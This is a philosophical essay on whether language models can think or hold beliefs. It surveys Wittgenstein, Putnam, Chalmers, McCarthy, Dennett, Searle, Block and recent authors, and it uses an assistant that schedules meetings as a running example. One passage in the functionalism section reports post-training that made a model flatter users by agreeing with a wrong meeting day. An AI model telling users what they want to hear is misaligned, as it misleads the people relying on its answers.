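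Wittgenstein returns to the question in sections 359 and 360 of *Philosophical Investigations*, his main later work. He asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and whether we should call the human body such a machine, since it surely comes as close as anything could. He then considers the objection that a machine surely cannot think, and says that this is not an empirical statement. We say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks. He adds that we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of spirits.

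Both sides can appeal to the phrase "what is like one". A chatbot converses more like a human being than any earlier machine did, but in most other ways it resembles one less than a doll does. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* holds that our concept of a thinking being is tied first to human appearance and then to coherent response. A chatbot can respond coherently but has no appearance at all, and ordinary usage before computers did not prepare speakers for that combination.

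Some philosophers think the present meaning of "think" already excludes machines. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) argues that we can literally ascribe psychological states only to living creatures, because a creature's biological nature matters to the psychological significance of what it does. If so, a community that decided to say that language models "think" would have given the word a second meaning. But the argument needs a clear distinction between living and nonliving things, and Wittgenstein doubted that there is one. Friedland (2005), in *Wittgenstein and the Aesthetic Robot's Handicap*, quotes his remark that the concept of a living being is as indeterminate as that of a language.

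### Putnam's robots

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the most careful argument that the question calls for a decision. *Robots* (Putnam, 1964) imagines a robot called Oscar who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological laws, with the same kinds of internal states, best explain the behaviour of both, whatever they are made of. Putnam asks whether Oscar is conscious, using the word broadly to cover thoughts, feelings and attitudes.

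Putnam finds the arguments against Oscar being conscious poor. One is that a robot only plays back its programmer's wit, as a gramophone record plays music. He answers that a programmer can build a system that learns and may one day produce jokes the programmer never thought of. He also notes that the usual arguments rely on robots being artefacts whose makers chose their behaviour in advance. If we discovered that superintelligent beings had made us in the same way, these arguments would prove that we aren't conscious.

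But Putnam finds no good argument on the other side either. Suppose, he says, that the robots build their own robots, which he calls ROBOTS. A robot philosopher might know every physical and psychological fact about a ROBOT and still wonder whether it has sensations. Putnam thinks we can plainly see that this philosopher is missing no further fact, and that we are in the same position towards Oscar. The question therefore "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", namely whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. Until we decide, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. Putnam prefers to say yes, because he thinks discriminating by the hardness of a body's parts is as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

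The ROBOTS are unlikely to persuade anyone who disagrees with him. Someone who believes that consciousness is a further fact will say that the robot philosopher has asked a good question but may have no way to answer it.

Putnam's decision comes up only after we know that a machine has the same psychology as a human being, which is something we have to discover. No one has shown this for any language model, and language models already clearly differ from people in how they remember corrections. People who apply Putnam's conclusion to present chatbots leave out the condition that made it plausible.

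*Mere Robots and Others*, the comment that follows Putnam's paper in the journal, also questions whether "decision" is the right word. It begins with another remark of Wittgenstein's, that his attitude towards another human being is an attitude towards a soul, and that he is not of the opinion that the other has one. The commentator thinks Putnam is too ready to "give robots the vote", but admits that we might "helplessly" accept a robot as one of us if it talked incessantly. That would not be a decision, just as the scientists who sighed with relief when the amoeba divided had not decided anything.

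### Banning the word

One can test whether a dispute is about words. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers (2011) counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. His opening example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel are, but whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

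Chalmers's test is to forbid the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms, and ask the parties to state their disagreement without them. If they can state a disagreement that is part of the old one and isn't itself about words, the old one was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably verbal. As a rough check that the new disagreement is part of the old one, Chalmers suggests that if the parties came to agree that the new sentence is true, they should agree that the old sentence is true, and likewise for false.

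People who argue about whether submarines swim would have nothing left to argue about if they couldn't use the word "swim". There may well be a correct answer about English usage, perhaps in a dictionary, but Chalmers doesn't think this makes the dispute any less verbal.

Chalmers also insists that no sentence is verbal by itself. Whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on, so there can be no single verdict on whether disputes over "Machines can think" are verbal.

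### What is left of the dispute about thinking

Suppose Mara says that the assistant program thinks and Tom says that it doesn't. We forbid "think", "thought" and any word they both treat as a synonym. They could still disagree about at least three things:

1. Does the program hold information about the day of the meeting in some internal state that guides its output, so that the same state affects both the reminder and the room booking?
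2. Does its competence extend to new cases, such as a thread in which the organiser moves the meeting four times and then cancels one of the changes?
3. Does the program have any experience while it processes the emails?

Suppose Mara and Tom agree on the answers to all three questions (yes, mostly, and no). Mara still calls the program a thinker because it works through problems in steps, and Tom refuses because nothing is conscious of the steps. For such cases Chalmers recommends giving each meaning its own subscript. Mara and Tom can then agree that the program thinks₁ but does not think₂, and move on. Dijkstra's objection to the title *Giant Brains* may also have been a dispute of this kind.

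Tom and Mara might instead disagree about the first two questions. Tom suspects that the program picked "Tuesday" because the word came up often in the thread, and that a slightly different thread would defeat it. Mara expects it to cope. Forbidding the word doesn't end this dispute, but it makes it easier to settle, since they can test the program on new threads and researchers can look for the internal state. The rough check also gives the right result, because once both were convinced either way about whether stable information about the day guided the program's output, Mara would withdraw her claim or Tom would withdraw his denial.

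Experience is a different case. Suppose Mara suspects that the program has some faint experience, and Tom denies it. If Tom persuaded her that it had no experience at all, she would still say that the program thinks, because the steps are all she means by the word. By Chalmers's check, then, their disagreement about experience is real but is not part of their disagreement about thinking. They are having two arguments at once, and evidence that a model solves problems in steps will seem irrelevant to Tom, as it is in the argument about experience.

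The argument about experience might itself be verbal. If we forbid "experience", then "conscious", then "feel", Mara and Tom soon have no words in which to disagree. For most words, that would be a sign that the dispute was verbal. Chalmers thinks there are a few exceptions, which he calls bedrock concepts because they are so basic that we have no simpler terms in which to put the question. In his example, people agree about everything else concerning mice but disagree about whether mice are conscious. He treats the moral "ought" in the same way, so a dispute about how we ought to treat a program may remain even after we forbid every other disputed word.

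Chalmers admits that this is controversial. Daniel Dennett argued that once we have settled what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, no real question about its consciousness remains. If he is right, Mara and Tom can in principle settle everything by studying what the program does and how it works. On Chalmers's view, one of them could still be wrong after they completed that study. Putnam also disagrees with Chalmers here, because he holds that whether a robot like Oscar is conscious has no right answer until we decide.

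### When the choice of a word matters

Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that people who accept that a dispute is merely verbal generally conclude that they should declare it over. Mara and Tom can do that over coffee, but it is harder when something depends on the word.

One of Chomsky's own examples, whether a robot can murder, is such a case. Whether an aeroplane "flies" makes no difference to the passengers, but if a court held that a robot could murder, somebody would have to work out who goes to prison. Chalmers also lists "murder", along with "marriage" and "torture", as a word whose application can change people's lives. Mental words appear in ordinary promises too. Suppose a town council promises to consider every objection to a building plan, then has a language model summarise the objections and recommend a decision. The residents and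 the council may agree about every step the software takes and still need to settle whether anyone has considered the objections, because the council has kept its promise only if someone has.

Chalmers uses a phrase from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, "the ethics of terminology", for questions about what words ought to mean. He thinks ideal reasoners might be indifferent to these questions. But people draw inferences from a word before anyone has told them which sense to use, and those who hear that a program thinks may trust it more or begin to worry about its welfare. Putnam saw the second possibility in 1964, when he called his subject the civil rights of robots. Choosing to say "think" therefore matters, and people can have good or bad reasons for it even when the choice reports no new fact about the machine.

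The reasons come mostly from the questions that remained after the ban. Whether to let the program book rooms unsupervised depends on how it handles unfamiliar threads. On most views, whether anyone owes it moral concern depends at least partly on whether it has experiences. It would be a mistake to call the program a thinker first and infer the answers from that word. The council could avoid the argument next time by promising that a named official will read each objection in full.

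## The functional view of mental words

People who call mental words for machines "functional" may mean that the words are useful, because describing a program as believing something makes it easier to predict or repair. Or they may mean that the words are literally true of any system whose internal states play the right role, whatever it is made of. One can accept that the words are useful without accepting that they are true. Navigators, for example, can find a ship's position by treating the stars as points on a huge sphere that turns around the earth, although no such sphere exists.

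### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", drew a similar distinction in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He wrote that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it carries the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or fix it.

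McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it one goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. The thermostat has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. McCarthy considers this description legitimate, but he admits that nobody needs it to understand a thermostat and that he offers it partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. Its one small benefit is that it covers all thermostats of this kind, however they measure the temperature.

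Mental descriptions become more useful as machines become harder to understand. McCarthy considers a program whose complete listing we have, so in principle we could work out everything it will do. We may still be unable to observe its current state, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. A statement about what the program believes may also cover more cases than any number of simulations.

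McCarthy gives the example of a time-sharing system, which lets many people use one computer. A user complains that the system won't run his program. Possible explanations are that the system believes he doesn't want to run it, has just run it, or has used up his quota. McCarthy says that a person can often test such hypotheses while knowing surprisingly little about the system's inner workings. Dijkstra reported the opposite experience, that describing programs as believing things had always caused avoidable confusion. Neither man took measurements, but McCarthy's example shows how the words could help, since each hypothesis identifies a piece of stored information that the repairer can check. The repairer also doesn't have to imagine the program running step by step, as Dijkstra feared mental words would require.

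McCarthy's own house was a less favorable example. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Asking about beliefs gave him two places to look, but neither thermostat was mistaken, and the plumber found a stuck valve.

Ascribing beliefs explains nothing if we may do it whenever we like, so McCarthy listed tests for a whole assignment of beliefs. He wrote B(s, p) for "the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s". The beliefs should include obvious consequences of one another and be as consistent as possible. They should change sensibly, for example in response to observations or messages. The machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals, and it should believe what it asserts unless we have reason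 to ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. We should also prefer an assignment with fewer beliefs if it explains the behaviour equally well. This last test excludes stones, because we can explain everything they do without ascribing any beliefs.

McCarthy compares assigning beliefs to a machine with breaking a cipher. A codebreaker can't prove that her solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message, because more than one set of beliefs fits it. McCarthy mentions another set, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he can't say which set is better.

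We can apply McCarthy's definition of legitimacy to the sentence "The model thought the meeting was on Tuesday." The same sentence about a colleague would imply that she would have booked a room for Tuesday and that she will remember being corrected. For a language model, it may imply only that the model would have booked the room for Tuesday. McCarthy did not discuss such partial cases, but he wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time and refused to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". He would probably have ascribed the belief and treated the missing memory as a separate matter.

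### Dennett's chess player

McCarthy's tests leave open whether having a belief involves more than passing them. Daniel Dennett thought it involves little more. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's moves. From the physical stance, we calculate what the currents in its circuits will do. From the design stance, we read the program and assume that the machine runs it correctly. From the intentional stance, we assume that the machine wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and ask what it ought to do next. An opponent uses the intentional stance. If only one move saves the machine's queen, the opponent expects that move, and against a good program will usually be right.

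Taking the stance can also reveal a program's weaknesses. Dennett recalled hearing the designer of one chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". An opponent who heard this remark could expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no statement that the queen should come out early.

Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs. This turns a claim about usefulness into a claim about truth, and critics objected that it made beliefs convenient fictions. He answered them in *Real Patterns* (1991) with pictures of vertical bars made of black and white dots, to which he had added different amounts of random noise.

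Sending such a picture with 900 dots takes 900 bits if we send it dot by dot. If only nine dots break the pattern, we can send the rule for drawing the bars and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any dot, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the nine exceptions take 90 bits. If the noise is so strong that every dot is equally likely to be black or white, the rule doesn't shorten the message. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version. By this standard, a belief is real to the extent that ascribing it shortens the description.

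He applied the idea to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. People have worked out how to build a computer from such cells, so in principle they could build one that plays chess. Anyone could predict its moves by updating every cell, but asking what a good player would do takes vastly less work. McCarthy had already used the same game to argue that mental descriptions can be unavoidable. He imagined robots made of Life cells that know the exact laws and starting state of their world. Any simulation they run inside that world is slower than the world itself, so they can't calculate what their rivals will do next. He claimed without proof that, to compete, the robots would have to be programmed to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another.

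Two observers may also find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and predict that behaviour about equally well. Dennett accepted that no deeper fact then settles which observer is right about the system's beliefs. McCarthy expected such ties to be rare for any system of practical interest.

*Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (Van Dijk, 2025) extends this approach to language models. On this account, people ascribe understanding to one another because it lets them predict behaviour without considering the complicated mechanisms behind it. We should therefore ask when it is reasonable to picture a language model in the same way, rather than whether its understanding is "real".

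In practice this means comparing what different descriptions predict. Suppose an assistant program reads an email thread that mentions Tuesday five times, and the last message moves the meeting to Wednesday. If we treat the program as a sensible reader, we predict a reminder for Wednesday. If we suppose that it repeats the most frequent weekday, we predict Tuesday. When the first prediction fails, we can always keep the mental description by saying that the program falsely believed the meeting was still on Tuesday, but each such explanation adds another exception. If the simpler frequency rule predicts better over many threads, the mental description has lost its advantage.

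### Belief as a role

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role: what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. Many things are defined this way. A key, for example, can be a piece of metal, a plastic card or a number typed on a keypad, as long as it opens the lock. Successful prediction from outside is enough for Dennett's test, but functionalism usually requires particular states inside the system.

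The definition seems circular, because a belief leads to action only together with a desire, and vice versa. The philosopher David Lewis solved this by defining all the states at once. He compared the method to a detective announcing that X, Y and Z committed a murder and describing what each of them did. We can understand the story before we know who they are, and later find three people who fit it.

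For the meeting, a much simplified story might go as follows. There is a state X, and there are states G and H, such that:

- emails that set the meeting for Tuesday cause X;
- a request to remind everyone causes G, and a request to book a room causes H;
- X and G together cause a reminder for Tuesday, and X and H together cause a booking for Tuesday;
- an email that moves the meeting to Wednesday replaces X with a state that does the same for Wednesday.

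Anything with states that fit the story believes, while it is in state X, that the meeting is on Tuesday.

A language model does well on the causes of the belief. If we change "Tuesday" to "Friday" throughout the thread, a competent assistant program will normally send a reminder for Friday. A colleague might also learn the day by overhearing someone in the corridor, but functionalists needn't require that the belief can be acquired that way. Sensitivity to changes in the thread is a weak test by itself, since a thermostat's state also depends on its surroundings.

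The link with goals is harder to check. Depending on what the user requests, the same program can write a reminder, book a room, or warn the people who are away that day. The functional account requires one state, X, to contribute to all three outputs. But a program with three separate habits could produce the same outputs, so correct outputs alone can't show that X exists. It is also debatable whether a request in the context gives the program a goal or only an input with some of the same effects. Post-training gives the program a more lasting tendency to carry out requests, which is closer to what we mean by wanting something.

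Revision gives a mixed result. Within one conversation, an email that moves the meeting will usually raise the probability of "Wednesday", although the program in the original example missed it. The correction is lost in a new conversation unless the product has stored it. A language model might still have a belief that lasts only as long as the conversation, just as a person whose brain damage prevents lasting new memories can believe for a few minutes that lunch is on its way.

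A belief should also resist some influences. In the earlier post-training example, raters who liked agreement raised the probability of "Thursday" from 0.090 to 0.422, even though the emails had not changed. A functionalist can explain this in two ways. The user's hint may have changed the state that represents the day, or that state may have stayed the same and combined with a tendency to please, as when an employee tells the boss what he wants to hear. If the program agrees that the meeting is on Thursday and then books the room for Tuesday, the second explanation is more likely.

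Whether a system has beliefs depends on how much we include in the functional role of belief. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that people typically feel bad when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of the role, a system without it has no beliefs, however well it handles meetings. If the role requires only choosing between actions according to the circumstances, a chess computer has beliefs. Functionalism does not settle which version of the role is right, so two functionalists can agree about every state of a language model and still disagree about whether it believes anything.

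### Searle on thermostats and thirsty lawns

The American philosopher John Searle thought the thermostat showed what was wrong with the whole approach. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold and that it was just right. Searle says he admires McCarthy's courage. The anecdote makes the thermostat sound slightly stranger than it is in McCarthy's paper, where it has only one of these beliefs at a time.

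The joke reflects an argument that Searle gave in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats doesn't explain the distinction it was supposed to. But functionalists don't have to agree with McCarthy that thermostats have beliefs. A thermostat's state serves a single goal and can't combine with any other, whereas the meeting example requires a state that can serve several. A more demanding role for belief could exclude thermostats without excluding every machine.

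Searle's main argument in that paper applies to any program. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks. A common reply is that he is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that asking the English-speaking one about Chinese doesn't show whether the other understands it.

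Searle later described what he thought machines lack, which he called intrinsic intentionality. Intentionality is the philosophical term for a state's being about something. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he distinguishes a thirsty person, who has intrinsic intentionality, from a lawn that we call thirsty because it needs water. The lawn only behaves as if it wanted to drink, which he calls as-if intentionality. Words on a page do have meaning, but they derive it from the people who use them. He warns that if we refuse to separate as-if from intrinsic intentionality, we will have to say that water flowing downhill is trying to reach the bottom.

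Dennett replied with a story about someone who wants to survive into the twenty-fifth century in a freezing capsule and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots, so it must set itself goals that its builder never thought of. On Searle's view, all its goals would still derive from the builder's. But evolution built people in much the same way, as machines for preserving genes. Dennett concluded that if a derived origin prevents the robot from having real goals, it prevents us too. Searle could answer that each of us knows from our own case that we have real thoughts, however we evolved.

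The lawn example shows that a mental description can be convenient without being true, which is a good reason not to infer belief from usefulness alone. It doesn't show whether a language model is more like the lawn or the thirsty person. Searle relied on a further claim to settle that: thought depends on causal powers of the brain that no program has merely by being a program. He did not identify these powers precisely enough for anyone to check whether a machine has them.

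### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a hypothetical machine to show that good conversation is not enough for intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When the interrogator types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

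No one could build Block's machine. If the interrogator can choose from only 1,000 messages at each turn, there are 1,000²⁷ = 10⁸¹ different series of messages after 27 turns, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block knew this, but he only needed the machine to be possible in principle to show that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

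His machine is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that having a mind only requires behaving in the right way. Functionalists can agree with Block, because the table doesn't fit the story about the meeting. It has separate entries for a conversation that ends with a reminder and a conversation that ends with a room booking. A programmer could change "Tuesday" in one entry without affecting the other, so no single state contributes to both.

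Language models can't be tables of this kind either. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, far too little to store 10³⁰ replies. It must compute its replies to most conversations from something more compact, though this could still be a large collection of shortcuts, with no state that plays the role of a belief.

Block also argued against functionalism itself. He imagined the population of China connected by radio, with each person doing the job of one nerve cell, so that together they had the same functional organisation as a human mind. Block found it hard to accept that this arrangement would feel pain. His example is most persuasive about experience. The arrangement might still be able to store the date of a meeting and act on it.

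### The argument from observation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much stronger conclusion without relying on functionalism. They argue that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans, though they set consciousness aside. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers it. They then argue that whoever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whoever knows something believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals.

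They treat these connections as evidence rather than definitions, so a correct answer is a sign of knowledge but isn't what knowledge consists in. They therefore think Searle's room and Block's table don't threaten their view. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation doesn't change our minds. A sceptic would have to identify something that minds need and show that language models lack it. Much of the book examines candidates, such as a body or the concept of truth.

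Cappelen and Dever also object to starting with a theory of understanding and then checking whether models satisfy it. Biologists found frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we have Mandarin speakers talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on what a language is.

Sceptics may answer that appearances mislead us about chatbots. Cappelen and Dever reply that people can tell things with minds from things without them, with an accuracy they put at well over 99 per cent. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine, and ELIZA, they say, fooled people only briefly if at all. They conclude that since vast numbers of users have talked to chatbots at length and judge that the chatbots understand them, we should believe it unless we find evidence to the contrary.

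The figure of 99 per cent is weak evidence, because a high success rate can hide failure on rare cases. If 10 banknotes in 10,000 are forged, a cashier who accepts every note is right 99.9 per cent of the time but never catches a forgery. To find out whether she can detect forgeries, we have to test her on forgeries. Similarly, until recently almost everything that conversed fluently was a person, so our success with neighbours and refrigerators reveals little about how we would do with a fluent machine that had no mind. Cappelen and Dever consider the related worry that we detect people rather than minds, and answer that we readily ascribe minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But this shows only that we ascribe minds freely, as did the scientists who felt that an amoeba wanted to get loose. Chatbots may have minds, but our past successes give little support to that conclusion.

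Grzankowski and colleagues, who also defend some mental descriptions of language models, concede that popular opinion will not persuade a sceptic. They think it plausible that everyone who believes these models have minds is mistaken.

### Loose talk and pretence

Cappelen and Dever offer several tests which suggest that users mean "Claude answered my question" literally. The alternative is that they are speaking loosely, like someone who says dinner will be ready in an hour and doesn't mean exactly 3,600 seconds. Speakers usually withdraw loose talk when challenged. If you ask a man whether his refrigerator can really be angry, he says no, he means that the ice machine keeps turning off. But a woman asked whether ChatGPT really told her how to get from Heathrow to central London says yes, and adds that it gave her several options. Another test uses words such as "roughly", which adjust how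 loosely we are speaking when we say dinner will be ready in roughly an hour. "Claude roughly answered my question" instead means that the answer was a bit off the point, not that Claude did something a bit like answering. We can also say that Simon and ChatGPT both answered, using the same verb for both, although nobody would be speaking loosely about Simon.

Another suggestion is that users are pretending. Children at a make-believe tea party may agree that leaves are cups, so that when the wind blows a leaf away, a guest has lost her cup. Users might likewise treat text on the screen as a move in a game in which Claude speaks. Cappelen and Dever answer that people normally know when they are pretending and get tired of it. They can also change the rules, so that a broom that was a horse becomes a dragon. Users of chatbots don't think they are pretending, don't stop, and don't change the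 rules, for example by deciding that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" now counts as a question about films.

This is convincing against pretence. The tests for loose talk show less, partly because their example conversations are invented. A satnav also passes these tests. A driver who says that the satnav told her to take the ring road will insist that it really did, and she can say that Simon and the satnav both told her. Few drivers conclude that the satnav believes anything. Cappelen and Dever could accept, as McCarthy would, that it has a few small beliefs. They could instead say that "told" has a literal sense that doesn't require belief, but then users may be using that sense when they talk about ChatGPT. Either way, "ChatGPT told me" can be literally true without showing that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours.

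The tests might also give different results for different words. A user who insists that the program answered her question may hesitate to say that it really thought about the question.

### A leaner kind of belief

Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, defend a more cautious position that they call "modest inflationism". In their terms, an inflationist accepts at least some mental descriptions of language models, and a deflationist rejects them all. They reply to deflationists who appeal to the models' failures or to how developers trained them. They attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to the models more readily than consciousness.

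Grzankowski and colleagues argue that some mental states require more than others. They take an undemanding account of belief from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On this account, to believe that the meeting is on Tuesday is to have an internal state that represents the meeting as being on Tuesday and has the usual causes and effects of a belief. The state need not involve feelings. Consciousness requires experience, which many theorists think requires a closely integrated mind, emotional sensitivity and self-awareness. Grzankowski and colleagues find these hard to attribute even to sophisticated animals, and harder still to attribute to present language models. They think rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency may also require more than belief does. Their position therefore supports "The model believes the meeting is on Tuesday" better than "The model is thinking it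 over."

They use ordinary speech as evidence in a different way from Cappelen and Dever. The everyday word "plant" helped biologists decide which natural group to study, although they later found that kelp, which many people would call a plant, doesn't belong to it. Similarly, if people readily say that chatbots believe things, a scientific account of belief should try to include such cases, though it may exclude some. Ordinary usage then helps determine what "belief" covers, without the assumption that speakers can detect beliefs.

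Grzankowski and colleagues themselves raise the most obvious objection, that Fodor's account of belief may be wrong. If it is, it is unclear why a system that satisfies it should count as having beliefs. If they mean only "belief as Fodor defines it", their claim becomes trivial. They answer that the account describes a real and simple kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief", even if human belief involves more.

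Like one of Chalmers's subscripts, the name "F-belief" marks which sense of "belief" the speaker intends. Grzankowski and colleagues also claim that F-belief is genuinely mental, which a deflationist can reject. She might grant that the program has a state that represents the day and guides what it does, and still call it information processing. The two sides would then agree about the program but disagree about what deserves to be called a mind. If she doubts that the program has such a state, researchers can look for it. Grzankowski and colleagues treat the claim that language models sometimes have F-beliefs only as a working hypothesis.

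## Whether predicting the next token rules out thinking

Researchers can look inside a language model for a state that works like a belief. Many deflationists think nobody needs to look, because they already know what the model does. Their argument has two premises:

1. A language model only estimates conditional token distributions.
2. Estimating conditional token distributions is not thinking.

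Some critics conclude that a language model does not think because it works by predicting the next token. Cappelen and Dever quote a popular version of this argument from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called these models "little more than autocomplete on steroids".

### The word "only"

Without "only", the first premise describes the output format of every language model, although after training on rewards the probabilities no longer simply estimate how people write. But without "only", the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose we give Mara an email thread that breaks off after "So the meeting is now on" and pay her according to how well she assigns probabilities to the next word. She reads the thread, works out that the organiser has moved the meeting twice, and gives "Wednesday" 95 per cent. She has estimated a distribution by thinking. The second premise is true in the sense that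 estimating a distribution, like filling in a tax form, is a task, which a person can do with a lot of thought or very little.

If we put "only" back, the first premise means that nothing that happens in the model counts as thinking. The conclusion then follows, but the premise assumes what the deflationist set out to show. Cappelen and Dever call the step from "it is X" to "it is just X" the "just an X" fallacy. They point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but nobody infers that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil and also a work of art.

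A more careful sceptic adds that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that this begs the question. If "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has admitted that the system does these things, and if it doesn't, she has assumed that the system can't do them. This reply is too quick, because she can describe the evidence neutrally, as text that people take for answers, and then try to explain how the system produces it without mentioning understanding. She would succeed for a simple enough device. But nobody has such an explanation for language models, and Cappelen and Dever are right that producing one would be a massive undertaking.

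### One objective, many methods

Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the next token get the same training loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

A network trained to predict the next token in sums written as text, such as "47 + 38 =", could memorise the answers or learn to add the digits and carry, with the same objective in either case. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so memorising all their sums is feasible, and both methods would give the same loss on them. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a network that gets nearly all of those sums right must be doing something other than looking up the answers.

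Grzankowski and colleagues use this kind of example to argue that "next-token prediction on broad data" is an extremely general description that covers many tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a task in logic. A model may fail to learn any logic from such examples, but nothing in the objective prevents it from learning some.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because a model was trained to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does, so it cannot reason. They object that this leaves out post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of it. Lin adds that a deployed product often runs the model in a loop with other software, such as a search tool or a calendar, and feeds the results back into the context. The model still predicts a token at each step,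 but the loop as a whole can complete tasks such as booking a room.

### Two coins

Some people go further and say that good prediction requires understanding. A small example shows how much of this is right.

Someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A predictor sees the results and has to give the probability that the next flip is heads, without being told which coin was picked.

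Suppose the first two flips are heads. The first coin does this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Since both coins were equally likely at the start, the probability that this is the first coin is now 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. To forecast the third flip, we average the two coins using these weights:

0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 ≈ 0.89

Each coin has a 0.09 probability of landing heads and then tails. If the first two flips come out that way, we have learned nothing about which coin it is, and the right forecast is 0.5.

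A predictor could always output 0.5, the frequency of heads over many games. After two heads, its average loss would be about 0.69, compared with about 0.35 for a predictor that outputs 0.89. Training only on predicting the next flip therefore rewards a predictor for tracking something that is never in its data.

Statisticians call the probabilities of the hidden possibilities, here 0.988 and 0.012, a belief state. The term long predates chatbots, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces the idea back to 1965 in research on automated decisions.

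The example shows that a system trained only to predict flips can have information about the coin. The best possible predictor must respond differently to histories that call for different forecasts, and in this game those histories differ in what they reveal about the coin.

It proves much less about belief in the ordinary sense. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by nine, and each tail divides them by nine, so only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters. We could build a perfect predictor out of a wheel that turns one notch forward for heads and one notch back for tails. Beside each notch we print a forecast, with 0.5 at the start, 0.82 one notch forward, 0.89 two notches forward, and so on. The wheel's position encodes the belief state exactly, but few people would say that the wheel thinks it is dealing with the first coin. Its position only selects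 a printed number. The wheel can't use the same information to turn down a bet or to suspect that somebody has swapped the coins. McCarthy, who granted beliefs to thermostats, might have granted the wheel a very simple belief, but a functionalist who expects a belief to serve several goals would not.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The wheel is a counterexample, since no predictor can do better at this game and it understands nothing about coins.

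Text, however, has far more structure than coin flips, and that structure matters more than the training objective. The day of a meeting affects what people write in a reminder, a room booking and an apology from someone who is away. A predictor could handle each of these separately, but if it uses one state, which encodes the day, for all of them, that state begins to resemble the one the functionalist describes.

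### Belief states in trained networks

The coin example concerns an ideal predictor, so it doesn't show whether real networks contain belief states. Shai and colleagues tested this on small versions of the transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all large language models.

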